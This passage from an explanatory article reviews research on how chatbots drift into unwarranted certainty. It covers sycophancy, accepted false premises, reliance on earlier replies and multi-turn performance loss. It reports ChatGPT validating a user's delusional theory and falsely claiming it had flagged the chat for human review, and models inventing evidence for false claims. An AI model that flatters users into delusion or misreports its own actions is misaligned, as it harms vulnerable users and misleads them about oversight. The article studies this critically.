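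The episode ended when Brooks described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". This was close to a fresh-chat comparison, in which someone puts the same question to the same model in a new conversation to see what the history changed. But Brooks changed the model as well as the conversation, so this case alone doesn't show which change made the difference, or whether a new chat with ChatGPT would have given him the same answer weeks earlier.

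When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it at first defended the theory. After a long exchange it conceded that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight", and on 24 May it described the episode as words "Repeated enough to feel sacred". That is a good description of drift, but it is no more reliable as testimony than the earlier reassurances. ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. Nolan reports that Adler found this convincing enough to ask OpenAI whether the chatbot could now do this, and the company confirmed that it could not.

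Adler also ran OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that label messages by type, on one of the conversations. Of more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, they flagged about 83 per cent for over-validation and 86 per cent for unwavering agreement, though the rates varied between conversations. The high rates suggest that sycophancy contributed, but they measure agreement with Brooks, not how firmly ChatGPT stated the theory. Some of what ChatGPT told him, such as the claim about human review, was also false from the start and so was not a result of drift.

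The complaint identifies the model as GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. OpenAI told Nolan that the exchanges were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

### Chat logs from other users

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o and some with GPT-5, though the researchers couldn't identify the model for nine users. Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light.

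A Gemini model labelled the messages, and it matched the majority judgement of human raters 78 per cent of the time on a sample. By its count, the chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent of their messages. The researchers also report that chatbots often rephrase what the user said and then extrapolate from it. In one exchange, a user recalled discussing how an AI's inability to feel stillness "could be a bar to sentience". The chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". The chatbot's wording is hardly firmer than the user's, since the idea is still only "potential", but the idea now seems important enough to build on.

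These users came forward, many through a support group, because they had been harmed, so the figures don't describe chatbot users in general. The study also isn't entirely independent of the Brooks case, since the researchers thank Brooks in the acknowledgements for helping them reach participants.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used largely the same logs to ask what keeps a delusion going from one message to the next. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every endorsing message makes later endorsements more likely, with an effect that fades over time. After t further messages by the speaker it influences, what remains of the effect is:

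β × 2^(−t/h)

Here β is the initial strength and h is the half-life, the number of messages it takes for the effect to halve. Effects from successive messages add up. The researchers measure them in log-odds, a scale on which an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Who influences whom | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in messages (h) | Average accumulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
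| User influences chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot influences user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User influences own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot influences own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When a user endorsed a delusion, the chatbot became much more likely to endorse one too, but most of this effect was gone after a single reply. The chatbot's own endorsements had a weaker initial effect that lasted longer, with about a quarter of it left five replies later. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would also endorse a delusion. They also had more chance to accumulate, because the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 per cent of their messages and the users in 15.3 per cent of theirs.

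This fits the theatre example, where the developer expresses enthusiasm once and the chatbot maintains the claim for three more replies. But the study shows only that some messages help to predict later ones. Mehta and colleagues point out that an unmeasured factor could explain part of the pattern, and that deliberately prolonging people's delusions in an experiment would be unethical. One such factor could be a lasting topic. If a user spends a whole evening on time travel, the chatbot's messages from that evening will resemble one another even if none influenced the next.

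The labels also miss most of the steps between supposing something and being certain of it. They exclude hypothetical, fictional and joking statements, so they can separate "suppose" from a sincere endorsement, but they may not capture a change from "perhaps" to "certainly" within sincere talk. Nobody followed a single claim through the logs, either. Even so, supposition seems to have turned into belief in some of the conversations. Moore and colleagues report that one user started by having a chatbot write fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

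## Why does a model accept an unproven premise from the user?

Someone who has devised a teaching method asks a chatbot, "How should I price the method, given that it doubles retention?" The question is about price, and "given that" presents the doubling as established. A helpful chatbot finds that local tutors charge about £30 an hour, adds £15 because pupils will remember twice as much, and suggests £45. It never claims that retention doubles, but that is its only reason for adding the £15.

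If the teacher had asked "Does my method double retention?", the chatbot might have asked how many pupils took part and what the teacher compared them with. But the teacher asked about pricing and treated the doubling as settled, so the chatbot would have to set the pricing question aside to ask about the evidence. If it doesn't, the doubling enters the common ground by accommodation, which means it becomes a shared assumption because nobody challenged it, and the next request, perhaps for a brochure, will build on it.

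Most experiments on this first step of drift use false premises so that researchers can score the replies. These experiments show how readily models accept a premise. The teacher's premise may be true, but the chatbot would have no more evidence for it than for a false one.

### Stronger wording, more agreement

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each with a known verdict. Every claim was presented in five wordings, from a neutral question to a demand for a report. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile.

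They tested six models in December 2025 and January 2026, with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) on and with it off or at its lowest setting. Newer models have since overtaken all six. GPT-OSS 20B, one of the six, classified each answer as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or neutral, and on a sample its labels closely matched those of human annotators. The table gives the share of false claims that three of the models disputed with reasoning on.

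| How the query begins | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you verify whether..." | 84.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| "It has come to my attention that..." | 79.2% | 71.1% | 68.7% |
| "It is widely accepted that..." | 76.4% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| "I have found credible sources stating that..." (asks for an article) | 70.3% | 61.4% | 50.2% |
| "Compile a comprehensive report confirming that..." | 58.8% | 63.3% | 29.6% |

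Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. Even with reasoning, the six models failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims. That range counts neutral answers as failures and averages over all five wordings, including the one that presupposes nothing. When the user demanded a report, the models failed to challenge 37 to 70 per cent.

Some of these failures are due to missing knowledge, since the models missed 15 to 21 per cent of the false claims even in the neutral wording. The last two wordings also change the task, because a user who demands a report confirming something may get a one-sided report simply because they asked for one. The drop between "Can you verify whether" and "It is widely accepted that" is a fairer measure of the wording's effect, since the user is still asking for information in both. That drop was about 8 to 15 points, depending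 on the model.

Stronger wording also made the models agree more often with true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning on, endorsed 80 per cent of them in the neutral wording and 91 per cent when the user demanded a report. The researchers used the same five wordings for true and false claims, so a confident tone did not indicate whether a claim was true.

A much smaller group of claims had a mixed verdict, so they are the closest match in this experiment to the teacher's unproven doubling. The right response to these claims was to stay neutral, but with reasoning on, the models did so only 4 to 18 per cent of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning lowered the rate from 18.5 to 5 per cent.

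Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57 per cent, the model's reasoning expressed uncertainty, but its answer backed the claim. In 43 per cent, the reasoning showed the model selecting facts that supported the claim, leaving out contrary ones or misrepresenting them. About 12 per cent contained invented evidence, almost always where the user had asked for an article or report. The sample included only failures, so the figures don't show how often doubts disappear in general. But they show that a model's doubt can disappear within a single reply, even without a long conversation.

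### When the model knows better

A model that doesn't know where the Sphinx is can hardly correct a user who puts it in the wrong place. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* tests each fact in two ways to separate this kind of ignorance from reluctance to object. The researchers questioned GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in German about the positions four German parties held before the 2024 European elections. A direct question asked whether the far-right AfD favoured permanent border controls, which it did. A loaded question asked whether voters resented the fact that the AfD did not favour such controls.

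GPT-4o went along with the false premise in 41 per cent of its replies to loaded questions and rejected it in 38 per cent. The rest were too vague to classify. Mistral went along with it in 64 per cent and rejected it in 10 per cent, while almost half of Llama's replies were vague.

To measure what a model knew, the researchers asked six direct questions about each fact, three where the correct answer was yes and three where it was no. They asked each loaded question three times. When GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the false premise all three times for 53 per cent of the loaded questions. When it had answered four or five correctly, the most common outcome was accepting the premise all three times. Even when Mistral had answered all six correctly, it accepted the premise all three times for a third of the loaded questions.

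Knowledge helps, at least for GPT-4o, but it often isn't enough. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a similar problem in medicine, where models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical requests even though they had the information to do so.

A model may accept an unproven premise partly because it tends to avoid contradicting the user. On the direct political questions, GPT-4o was right 90 per cent of the time when the correct answer was yes, but only 64 per cent of the time when it was no. For Mistral the figures were 80 and 43 per cent. The researchers compare this to face-saving, in which people avoid contradicting others to protect their self-image. People do this even with robots, which have no self-image to protect. Models may have picked up the habit from text that people wrote, though this experiment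 can't separate that influence from the effects of later training. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) also draws on the study of human conversation to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

### "I believe that X" and "X"

The teacher might instead have written, "I believe my method doubles retention." A chatbot that kept "the user believes X" separate from "X" could record the belief without accepting X as true. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models distinguish fact, belief and knowledge. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a larger version of the study in November 2025.

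That version tested 24 models on 13,000 questions, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). In the most relevant part, a user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. For older models the figure was 38.6 per cent. When the belief belonged to someone else ("Mary believes that..."), accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent in the newer models and 15.5 per cent in the older ones. The newer models judged plain true and false statements correctly about 91 per cent of the time, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain their trouble with first-person beliefs.

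James Zou, who led the study with Mirac Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. He tells ChatGPT he believes that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth, which doesn't answer his question. The models in the study corrected false beliefs that they should first have acknowledged, but Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* misreported this as a failure to correct false beliefs.

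*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated this part of the test with 18 wordings on ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. With "I believe", the models acknowledged true beliefs 28 percentage points more often than false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", the models acknowledged false beliefs 14 points more often than true ones.

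The models seemed to be answering whether X was true, not whether someone believed it. When they checked the truth of X in their written reasoning, they answered correctly about a false belief 25 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent when they didn't. Telling them not to fact-check raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48 to 81 per cent, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37 per cent.

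This is mildly encouraging, because the models could usually distinguish "the user supposes X" from "X" once the task was clear. But the claims in the test were plainly true or plainly false, so they could be checked, whereas nobody can look up whether this teacher's method doubles retention. The test also covers only "I suppose that X", which expresses a weak belief, and not "Suppose X", which proposes an assumption. And each test was a single message, so the results don't show whether a model still makes the distinction when it writes a brochure ten turns later.

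Models correct "I believe that X" too eagerly and "given that X" too rarely. The most likely explanation is that "Do I believe that X?" draws attention to X, while the pricing question draws attention to the price. A user's certainty also seems to have opposite effects in the two cases. When users said they were "100% confident" of something false, the five largest models in Nguyen and Salim's test became 18 to 48 points worse at acknowledging the belief. In the experiment by Sathyanathan and colleagues, confident wording made models more likely to go along with the claim. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, the teacher would get a more critical reply by stating the claim in its own sentence than by putting it after "given that".

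### What training on approval rewards

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. Developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

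Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a model agree more with users who are wrong. In a simplified version of their result, every answer that agrees with the user gets one score and every answer that corrects the user gets another. Write g for the first score minus the second, and k for how hard the developers push towards high scores. Then:

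odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before × e^(k × g)

Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20 per cent of the time before training, or at odds of 1 to 4. If g and k are both 1, training multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and the model then agrees 40 per cent of the time. If k is 2 instead, it agrees 65 per cent of the time. If the scores favour correction, g is negative and the same training makes the model agree less. If the model never agreed with the mistake before training, there is no tendency for training to amplify.

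Shapira and colleagues tested whether answers that agree with a user's mistake score higher than answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added a mistaken view from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. On those prompts, the reward encourages a model to endorse a mistaken guess even when the user has said they are unsure.

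The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that a public reward model scored highest. With more answers to choose from, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A model also agreed with mistaken users more after RLHF than before it. However, the formula assumes perfect training on unlimited data, and the reward models used for commercial chatbots may behave differently from the public ones.

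Raters could prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts earlier research on preference data from Anthropic, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. The same paper notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Allan Brooks's conversation with GPT-4o took place the following month, so withdrawing the update did not end the problem.

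The mathematics applies to any feature of an answer, including how confident it sounds. If raters prefer "Charge £45" to "If the doubling is real, charge £45", training will tend to remove the "if". There is less evidence for this than for agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not measure hedging. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, the researcher Pablo Haya Coll cites OpenAI's argument that common evaluations reward confident, complete answers over admissions of ignorance, so models learn to guess.

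Training for reasoning may add to this. Developers mostly use problems with definite solutions, such as mathematics and coding. In *AI's Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse* (IEEE Spectrum), Zou argues that this training carries over poorly to working out what a person believes. Sathyanathan and colleagues similarly suggest that training for a single correct answer pushes models towards a confident conclusion even when the evidence is weak. That would fit the models' poor record on mixed claims, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

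### Why not challenge everything?

Cooperative people routinely accept premises without proof. If Bob had demanded proof that Alice had a sister before discussing the meeting, she would have found him tiresome. A chatbot that questioned every premise would be just as tiresome, and it would often be doubting something true.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares simply answering questions with methods designed to catch false premises, such as listing a question's presuppositions and checking each one. The methods that did better on questions with false premises generally did worse on questions with true ones. The problem was in the fact-checking, where models tended to reject any premise they couldn't confirm.

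False premises are also less common in real chats than in most tests. Wang and colleagues found them in about 13 of 100 questions from a collection of real conversations. When they weighted their results to match that rate, simply answering the question performed best.

One reason for a model to accept unproven premises is that checking them can produce more mistaken objections than correct ones. In its best setting, with web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94 per cent of false premises built from an online database of facts and accepted 76 per cent of the true ones. At those rates, if 100 questions each contained one premise and 13 of the premises were false, the model would catch about 12 false premises but also dispute about 21 true ones, so almost two-thirds of its objections would be mistaken. On questions about cancer, it accepted at most a third of the true premises in any setting.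 Wang and colleagues point out that false premises may be more common in medicine and law, which would make checking more worthwhile there, but only if models became more accurate at it.

A premise also matters more when the answer depends on it. If the teacher asks which colour the brochure should be, "given that the method doubles retention", the chatbot can leave the claim unchallenged because the answer is the same either way. It can't do that if the teacher asks about the price, because without the doubling there is no case for the extra £15.

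Rejecting the premise would also be a mistake. Nobody has shown whether the method doubles retention, so a model that denied it would replace one unsupported claim with another. It could instead answer the question and keep the condition: "If your method really does double retention, £45 is defensible. Until you've tested that, I'd start nearer the £30 other tutors charge."

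## Why does a model come to rely on what it has already said?

Imagine the teacher had asked more cautiously, "Suppose my method doubles retention. What could I charge?", and the chatbot had given a conditional answer. The teacher then asks for a brochure, and the chatbot writes the headline "Remember twice as much", because brochures don't usually open with a condition. It goes on to write a letter to parents, a timetable, a price list and a grant application, which all mention the doubling. The claim has now appeared five times without the word "suppose", which occurs only once, near the top of the transcript.

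The model continues the whole transcript, and in most documents a claim that keeps appearing without qualification is one the writer accepts. Sudden doubt about the doubling in a sixth document would be an odd continuation of the other five. So the chatbot may keep asserting the doubling even if the teacher never insists on it. This tendency follows from how models produce text, but we can't tell from that how strong it is.

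### One guess counted six times

Bayes' rule shows how much error repetition could cause. Suppose the teacher's claim starts with a 30 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 3 to 7. The brochure and the other four documents should leave those odds unchanged, as with the repeated mentions of the parking charge.

Now suppose a reader mistakes each restatement for a separate piece of evidence, 1.5 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Then:

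odds after five restatements = 3/7 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 3.25

Odds of 3.25 to 1 are a probability of about 76 per cent. The probability rises to that level through 39, 49, 59 and 68 per cent, so no single step looks alarming. Ten restatements would raise it to 96 per cent. A ratio of 1.5 would be modest for a report from an independent observer, but it is a mistake to apply it five times to documents that all derive from the same supposition.

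This example only illustrates double counting, and the experiments described earlier don't settle whether models make this mistake with their own guesses.

Researchers first described a related problem within single answers. In 2023 they used the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a wrong answer and then made further false claims to justify it. The models could often recognise those claims as false when shown them separately. Both models are long out of date, but the pattern is relevant here because the further errors came from the earlier wrong answer rather than from ignorance.

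### Instructions in pieces

The most detailed evidence about longer conversations comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks that models can do when given the whole instruction at once, and gave the models the same information one piece at a time. One example is a school arithmetic problem in which Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours.

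In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he is preparing for a fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the model answers just before the user mentions melting, it will probably say three hours, which is sensible given what it has been told but assumes that no snowballs melt. Once the user mentions melting, the model has to notice that assumption and recalculate.

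GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation, and nobody told the tested models that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. The researchers ran 600 instructions of six kinds on 15 models, ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

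Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces. These are GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100:

| Task | Whole instruction in one message | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Giving commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
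| Describing a table in a sentence | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column is a control in which the models receive the reworded pieces together. Across all models, scores were still about 95 per cent of those with the original instructions, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Laban and colleagues describe the overall fall as being from about 90 per cent to 65 per cent. They also report an average loss of 39 per cent, which is the mean of the relative losses on the six tasks. The second figure is safer to quote, because even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged only 78 per cent across the six tasks when given the whole instruction at once.

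The scoring also favored the longer conversations. According to the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), a model in a longer conversation received credit for the best answer it gave at any point, whereas a model given the full instruction at the start had only one attempt.

### The same model on a good day and a bad day

An average can fall because a model has become worse at a task or because its results have become more erratic. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction. They define aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile, roughly how well a model does when things go well, and unreliability as the distance between good and bad runs:

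unreliability = 90th percentile score − 10th percentile score

They illustrate the difference with ten imaginary tasks and a model whose average falls from 90 to 60 per cent. If the model now solves six of the tasks every time and never solves the other four, it has lost aptitude. If it solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, it can still do those nine but has become unreliable.

The real results were closer to the unreliable case. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. Good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart. So the model could often solve the task from the information in the conversation, but whether it did depended on how that conversation happened to go.

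Models choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability dropped from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received the whole instruction at once, but it stayed at around 30 when the information came in pieces, even with the simulated user also at the lowest temperature. Laban and colleagues suggest that one different word in an early reply can change the course of the rest of the conversation. That is what one would expect if each reply builds on the ones before it.

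### Early answers

On the programming and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when a model first proposed a full solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. All 15 models did better when they waited.

The likely reason is that a model answering early has to fill gaps with guesses, and those guesses stay in the transcript. But the researchers didn't assign models to answer early or late. A model may answer early on some kinds of problem and late on others, so part of the difference may come from the problems themselves.

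By the end of a conversation, the solutions were also 20 to 300 per cent longer than solutions to the same tasks given in one message. Even the programs that worked were 27 per cent longer on average, at 850 characters instead of 668. Laban and colleagues think the models kept patching their earlier attempts instead of discarding the assumptions behind them. This resembles old-hypothesis contamination, in which traces of an earlier interpretation survive after the user has corrected it.

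On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50 per cent higher than those with the longest. Two of the models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote out reasoning before answering, but their scores fell about as much as the others'. Their replies were a third longer on average, which gave them more room for assumptions.

In the summarising task, where the user supplied documents over several turns, the models tended to neglect the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20 per cent of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8 per cent to documents from the second or third. Models may also neglect a caveat such as "suppose" in the third message of a long chat, but the task tested only documents.

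In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction across two messages made the results much less reliable, and splitting it into more pieces changed little. Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, the same models translated it about as well as when they saw it all at once. New sentences don't usually change how earlier ones should be translated, so an early answer does little harm.

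This study measured reliance on early guesses, which is close to epistemic drift but not the same. The researchers scored the answers and didn't track how firmly the models stated their assumptions. In the snowball problem, the user also eventually mentions the melting, which gives the model a chance to correct itself, whereas the teacher never supplies a figure for retention. If models often keep a guess even after they get the missing fact, they are unlikely to drop one without it.

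### Have newer models improved?

Newer models seem to have improved somewhat. Laban and his team later repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onwards, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 per cent. The largest gains were in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same six kinds of task. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok had the highest scores on whole instructions but not the smallest loss, so a high score in one message doesn't guarantee a small loss over several.

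The problem extends to questions that require a model to combine several facts. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting such questions across messages lowered performance, with or without a search system to fetch relevant documents. Llama-3.3-70B was 5.1 points ahead of a Gemma model when the question came in one message, but about level with it when the question was split across several.

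### Repeating what the user said

If models simply lose track of scattered information, repeating it should help. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating it on the four tasks that have a right answer. In one, every message repeated all the earlier pieces before adding a new one. In the other, the conversation was unchanged except for an extra message at the end that restated everything.

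| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the pieces at every turn recovered about a third of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and less than a fifth for GPT-4o. Restating them at the end recovered about half for both. The second method is hard to use in a real chatbot, because the last message can't be identified in advance.

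In both the second and last rows, the model had every piece of the instruction in a single message just before it answered. GPT-4o scored 76.6 when the old conversation came before that message and 90.9 when it didn't. Since no information was missing in either case, something in the earlier turns lowered the score by about 14 points. This comparison doesn't show whether it was the model's wrong answers, the user's fragments or just the extra text.

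Laban and colleagues recommend that users ask the chatbot to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. The teacher should check that the consolidated version still includes the word "suppose". If it presented the doubling of retention as fact, the problem would carry over into the new chat.

### Does the model misread the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance falls but disagree about why. They consider it reasonable for a model to make an early assumption, since its training rewards helpful answers and discourages endless questions. The problem, they argue, is that the model takes a fragmentary reply from the user as confirmation of its assumption, when the user meant to correct it or was merely continuing.

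They express this by splitting a model's performance into two parts. If C is the conversation so far, I a possible reading of what the user wants and R a response, then:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The sum runs over every possible reading. P(I | C) is the chance that the model settles on a particular reading, and P(R | I) is the chance that it produces the response given that reading. Suppose a model solves 95 per cent of the tasks it understands but understands only half of them. If every misunderstanding leads to failure, it will solve about 48 per cent of all tasks, even though its underlying skill hasn't changed.

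To test the idea, Liu and colleagues added a second model, called a mediator, between the user and the assistant. It reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. A third model writes the mediator's rules by comparing a few failed conversations with the full instructions that worked. One rule is to assume that a user isn't satisfied with a solution unless they have explicitly approved it. This is the opposite of Lewis's rule of accommodation, under which a claim stands if nobody objects.

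The mediator helped all three models they tested. The scores are averages over programming, database queries, software commands and arithmetic.

| Model | One piece per turn | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 60.8 | 81.9 |

With whole instructions, all three scored between about 87 and 95, so the mediator recovered roughly half of the loss or more. Better memory helped far less. GPT-4o-mini reached only 56.5 with a system that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation, and 54.7 with summaries. This is good evidence that models don't get lost mainly because they forget what the user said.

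The improvement is weaker evidence that misread intent is the only cause. The assistant receives the mediator's request instead of the conversation, so it no longer sees its own earlier answers. Under one of the example rules, the mediator even ignores what the AI said and uses only what the user provided. If a model's early guesses mislead it, removing them should also improve its answers, so both explanations predict the improvement.

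The formula also assumes that once a model has identified what the user wants, the rest of the conversation makes no difference to its answer. But when Laban and colleagues restated the whole request at the end, GPT-4o still did much worse than it did without the earlier conversation. The earlier turns would still be the cause of the drop even if they had led the model to misread the complete request.

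Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because weak and strong models lose about the same share of their performance. They give that share as about 60 per cent, but this appears to be a mistake, since the models in the original results kept roughly 60 per cent and lost 40. Newer models also lose less, which suggests that the share isn't fixed.

### Taking out the model's own replies

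A more direct test keeps the user's messages and removes what the model said. Li and colleagues took nearly 3,000 finished conversations and replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote a new final answer, which they scored as before.

Removing the model's earlier replies raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7, a small but statistically clear gain. The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involve giving commands to other software but fell by 13 points in programming, perhaps because earlier drafts contain work worth keeping. Four of the five models improved, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, while DeepSeek V3.2 got 15 points worse.

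The content of the replies mattered, not just their length. To test whether the gain came only from shortening the transcript, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 conversations where they could compare both methods, the gain was 6.9 points with the short replacement and 6.8 with the long one.

On tasks with a right answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, who left out or summarised the assistant's past replies and found that the replies were often unnecessary and sometimes harmful. But discarding all past replies would lose good work along with bad guesses.

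Li and colleagues then looked for the replies that caused the worse results. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it was given the whole instruction, and replaced one reply at a time, letting the model rewrite everything after it. In 64 per cent of these conversations, replacing at least one reply improved the result. In 48 per cent of those with a right or wrong answer, replacing a single reply turned failure into success.

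Most replies made no difference, but some were harmful. A reply's distance from the final message was almost unrelated to its effect, so a rule such as "ignore everything but the last few messages" would fail to exclude many of the harmful ones.

Some of the apparent rescues are probably luck, because models can give different answers to the same text. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the strongest single-reply effects twice, only 43 came out the same way all three times. The user's messages were also fixed in advance, whereas a real teacher who saw "Acknowledged" in place of a brochure would have written something different next.

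Together with the earlier tests, these results suggest that the model's replies and the user's scattered instructions both contribute to the drop in performance. The five models lost 18.6 points on average when instructions came in pieces, and removing their replies recovered only 2.7. Restating the user's instructions while keeping the replies recovered about half of the loss in GPT-4o. Giving the model the combined instructions with no earlier replies recovered nearly all of it. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and tasks.

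### What changes inside the model

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how far a conversation can move the internal marker for factuality described at the start.

The researchers used yes-or-no questions with known answers to find a direction in the activity of Gemma 3 27B along which true answers scored higher than false ones. Because such a direction might track only the answer the user expects, they included examples in which a user declares "opposite day" and wants wrong answers, and looked for a direction that separated true from false in both settings.

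For each set of questions they then added up:

margin = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

A positive margin means that the model's activity still separates true from false in the usual way. In a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, in which the model eventually calls itself a god, the margin for questions about chakras became negative, meaning that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. Gemma's accuracy on these questions fell from 78 per cent to zero. Its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent, so the conversation hadn't made the model equally unreliable on every topic.

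The result was similar when the researchers held the dialogue about consciousness with Gemma itself instead of replaying it. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, which hints that a larger model isn't automatically safer.

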